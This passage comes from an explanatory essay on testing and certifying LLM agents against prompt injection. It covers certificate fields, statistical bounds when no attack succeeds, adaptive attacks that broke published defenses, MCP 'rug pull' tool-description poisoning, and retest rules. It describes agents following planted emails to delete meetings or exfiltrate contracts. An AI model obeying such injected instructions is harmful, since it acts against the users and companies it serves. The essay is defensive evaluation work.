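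| Data sources | What the agent reads and who can write there | A mailbox open to anyone; files that only staff can edit |
| Safeguards | Filters, approval windows and blocked calls | A classifier that screens incoming mail |
| Attack budget | Entry points, number of attempts, what the attackers knew, and whether they could revise their text | 300 different planted emails, one attempt each, no revision |
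| Success rule | The event that counts, and how testers checked for it | The agent deletes a meeting, according to the calendar's own records |
| Results | Successes, where the other attacks stopped, and utility | 0 of 300; 92% of ordinary tasks completed |
| Date | Day of the test and date of expiry | December 1, 2026; expires March 1, 2027 |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character of a tool description changes its hash, so a program can check whether the description is still the one the testers saw.

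The results row should report utility and break down attack outcomes in more detail than a success rate does. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) points out that an agent may refuse the planted instruction, try to follow it and be stopped by a check on its tools, or follow it and leak data. An attack success rate counts the first two together as failed attacks, but an agent that depends on the check becomes dangerous as soon as someone removes it.

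A badly chosen success rule can overstate or understate the attack success rate. The rule that Shaw audited greatly overstated it, while *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of understatement. Four of the five benchmarks it examined mainly check for an exact match, such as a particular string or function call, and can miss attacks that succeed in a slightly different form. The testers also have to show that the attacks reached the agent. Shaw's corrected harness does not start a test if the task won't lead the agent to the planted text.

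*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) provides part of such a certificate, a machine-readable inventory of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, approval steps and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in an inventory for each of 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the inventories, such as removing an approval step. Their comparison program identified the type of every change, but it compares only what people have declared, so it would miss a change that nobody entered. The inventory also contains no attack results, so it describes what a hijacked agent could do but not how often attackers succeed.

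Zhu and Cai would add the cost of each run, how often a person intervened, and how severe the failures were. There is no common format for all this yet. When NIST sought comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing in early 2026, the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### What no successes in 300 attempts means

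The example certificate reports no successes in 300 attempts, which doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact formula for medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular harm. For 300 attempts it yields 0.99%. A simpler version, 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, gives 1% and works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

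With a bound of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 independent emails could still have up to a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Small tests give much looser bounds. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the attack never succeeded in 20 trials at the fourth tool, but the 95% interval still runs up to 16.1%.

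The attempts also have to be independent. If testers sent each of 30 emails ten times to an agent that always reacts to the same email in the same way, they would learn no more than from 30 attempts, and the bound would be about 10%. The testers must also be able to recognize when an attempt succeeds. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero harms, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

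The 1% bound also assumes that future emails will resemble the 300 in the test. Surgeons can usually make a similar assumption about their patients, because nobody selects the next patient to make the operation fail. Prompt injection breaks this assumption because an attacker wants the agent to fail and can write a kind of email that the test didn't include, to which the bound doesn't apply.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of them, one that marks text with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request, held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%. When an automated search revised the attacks in response to the results, more than 95% succeeded against each defense. People in a red-teaming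 competition also found 265 successful attacks on the first defense and 178 on the second. The low rates were accurate for the fixed attacks, but a buyer who relied on them would have greatly underestimated the risk from attackers who adapt.

Testers can get a more relevant bound by counting campaigns instead of single emails. In each campaign, an attacker might have 100 attempts and revise the text after every failure. If 300 independent campaigns all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate of such a campaign below about 1%. That would take 30,000 attempts, slightly more than the 26,220 attacked runs without defenses in INFUSE. The bound would still apply only to attackers with similar skill, knowledge and patience, so the certificate has to describe the attackers used in the test.

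### Adding an email tool

Suppose the company now gives the certified assistant a tool for sending email. The testers tried 300 times to make the agent delete meetings, but it could not have sent the supply contract to anyone during those tests. They therefore never tested theft by email, and their results are compatible with any success rate for that attack, from 0% to 100%.

If a model ignored 300 requests to delete a meeting, that is only weak evidence that it would also ignore a request to send a contract. In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, an attack's success depended more on what the attacker wanted than on where the text arrived. CAISI's test agent also showed new weaknesses once it had a command line.

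The record of the first test would be more useful if it included attempts that failed only because the agent lacked a tool. Suppose the planted emails had also asked for the contract, and in 45 of the 300 trials the agent searched the files for it and stopped only because it had no way to send it. The certificate would correctly report no thefts. But with a tool for sending mail, as many as 45 of the trials (15%) might have ended in theft. A record of those attempts would have clearly warned the company before it connected the tool.

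### Changes that should trigger a retest

Different changes call for different amounts of testing.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, reasoning setting or substitute model | Repeat the whole test |
| New action tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Test the new outcomes from every entry point |
| New reading tool, or a source that outsiders can now write to | Test attacks through that source |
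| Altered tool name, description or argument format | Suspend the tool, review the text, and repeat the attacks that use descriptions |
| New system prompt, harness version or safeguard settings | Repeat the tests that depended on them |
| New kind of attack becomes public | Try it on the certified configuration |
| No known change | Repeat the test on a fixed schedule |

The partial tests are enough only if a change to one part of the agent doesn't affect its behavior elsewhere. Even a harmless tool lengthens the context and might affect compliance with injected instructions, so testers should also rerun a sample of the old attacks after any change.

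Changes to tool descriptions after approval need special attention because they can themselves be attacks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". A server passes its security review with harmless tool descriptions and then replaces them with poisoned ones. When the catalog appeared in March, MCP applications did not alert users to such changes.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's full tool list, including versions and permissions, so that it stops working when the tools change. Before the agent uses a credential, a program hashes its current tools and refuses access if the two hashes differ. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write code and run tests acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials would remain valid under ordinary schemes, but here the hash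 no longer matches, so the program refuses access. *A2AS* (2025) also describes a certificate that a program enforces while the agent runs, and *SoK* recommends that agents log a signed record of their tool list and policies at every start.

For a closed-source tool, Zhou's hash covers only the public description and settings, so the owner could change the tool's code without changing the hash. Version numbers can miss changes too. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 16 MCP servers over 77 days, and the responses of seven tools drifted although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its responses are expected to change, but a version number can't be used to tell harmless drift from tampering.

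A certificate that lapsed at every change might not last long. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their published description within 30 days. If an agent used 20 servers that changed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one change in a month would be about even. This is only a rough guide, because Bharti studied the short blurb in the registry, not the tool descriptions that models read. With enough capacity to recheck 5% of servers, a policy of monitoring only those that had changed before caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash changes and checking the whole catalog periodically.

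A public certificate this detailed would also help attackers, who do better when they know which tools to prepare for. Zhou offers a partial solution, a cryptographic signature that lets an agent prove particular facts about its certificate, such as a limit on its permissions, without revealing the whole tool list.

### A million possible toolsets

An obvious objection to testing every possible toolset is that it would take too long. With 20 optional tools, there are 1,048,576 toolsets, and testing each one 300 times would take about 315 million trials. At one minute per trial, run one after another, the tests would take about 600 years, and they would have to be repeated for each new model version.

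The objection matters little to a company that runs one agent, since it needs to test only the toolset it uses. It matters mainly to sellers who want one certificate to cover all their customers. The number of possible toolsets can also be much larger than a million. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of MCP servers and found a median of eight tools per server, but 5% of them had 46 or more. Forty-six optional tools allow about 70 trillion toolsets.

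Testers could group the tools by what they can do. Four classes might be enough for a first attempt: tools that read outside content, read private data, change internal records, or send information out. Each class is either present or absent, which leaves 16 combinations and 4,800 trials. This grouping works only if tools in the same class behave alike, and small differences between tools have changed results before. Testers would also have to do the classifying themselves. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found no such labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and a malicious developer could supply a false label. Some tools belong in several classes, like the Notion search tool that could also send data out.

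A certifier could also test only the largest toolset that the certificate permits, since an agent with all 20 tools can cause any harm that an agent with some of them can. However, a smaller toolset may have a higher attack success rate. In the *SEAL* tests by Zhou and colleagues, even the attack prepared with larger toolsets succeeded at fewer steps with 20 tools than with four. The test was too small to rule out chance, but competition from other tools and a longer context could both weaken an attack.

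Removing a safe tool can also lead the agent to use a riskier one. If a customer switches off the calendar reader, for example, the agent may search the whole workspace and find a planted email. Testers should therefore test some small toolsets as well as the full one, each containing just the tools needed for one route from outside text to harm. An agent with four reading tools and three action tools has at most 12 such routes. Testing those 12 sets and the full one would take 3,900 trials and leave most toolsets untested.

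Results from other kinds of work can help testers decide which attacks to run first. Sakib and colleagues' predictions identified a model's weaker entry point in a new environment 76.9% of the time, so a certificate based on tests of only the predicted entry point would have missed the weaker one in almost a quarter of cases.

The way to cover many toolsets with the least testing is to enforce some limits outside the model. Suppose one of the 20 optional tools sends mail, and the mail server rejects any message from the agent to an address outside the company. That rule holds in all 524,288 toolsets that include the mail sender, half of those possible, so a laboratory needs to check it only once.

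The certificate would have to show that the model can't influence the limit. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a malicious tool description could fool the router that hid most tools from the agent, and the paper warns against using a router's choice to authorize an action. The mail rule also doesn't stop the agent from putting data into a web address or giving the manager a false delivery date, so testers would still have to attack the agent to learn how often it does either.
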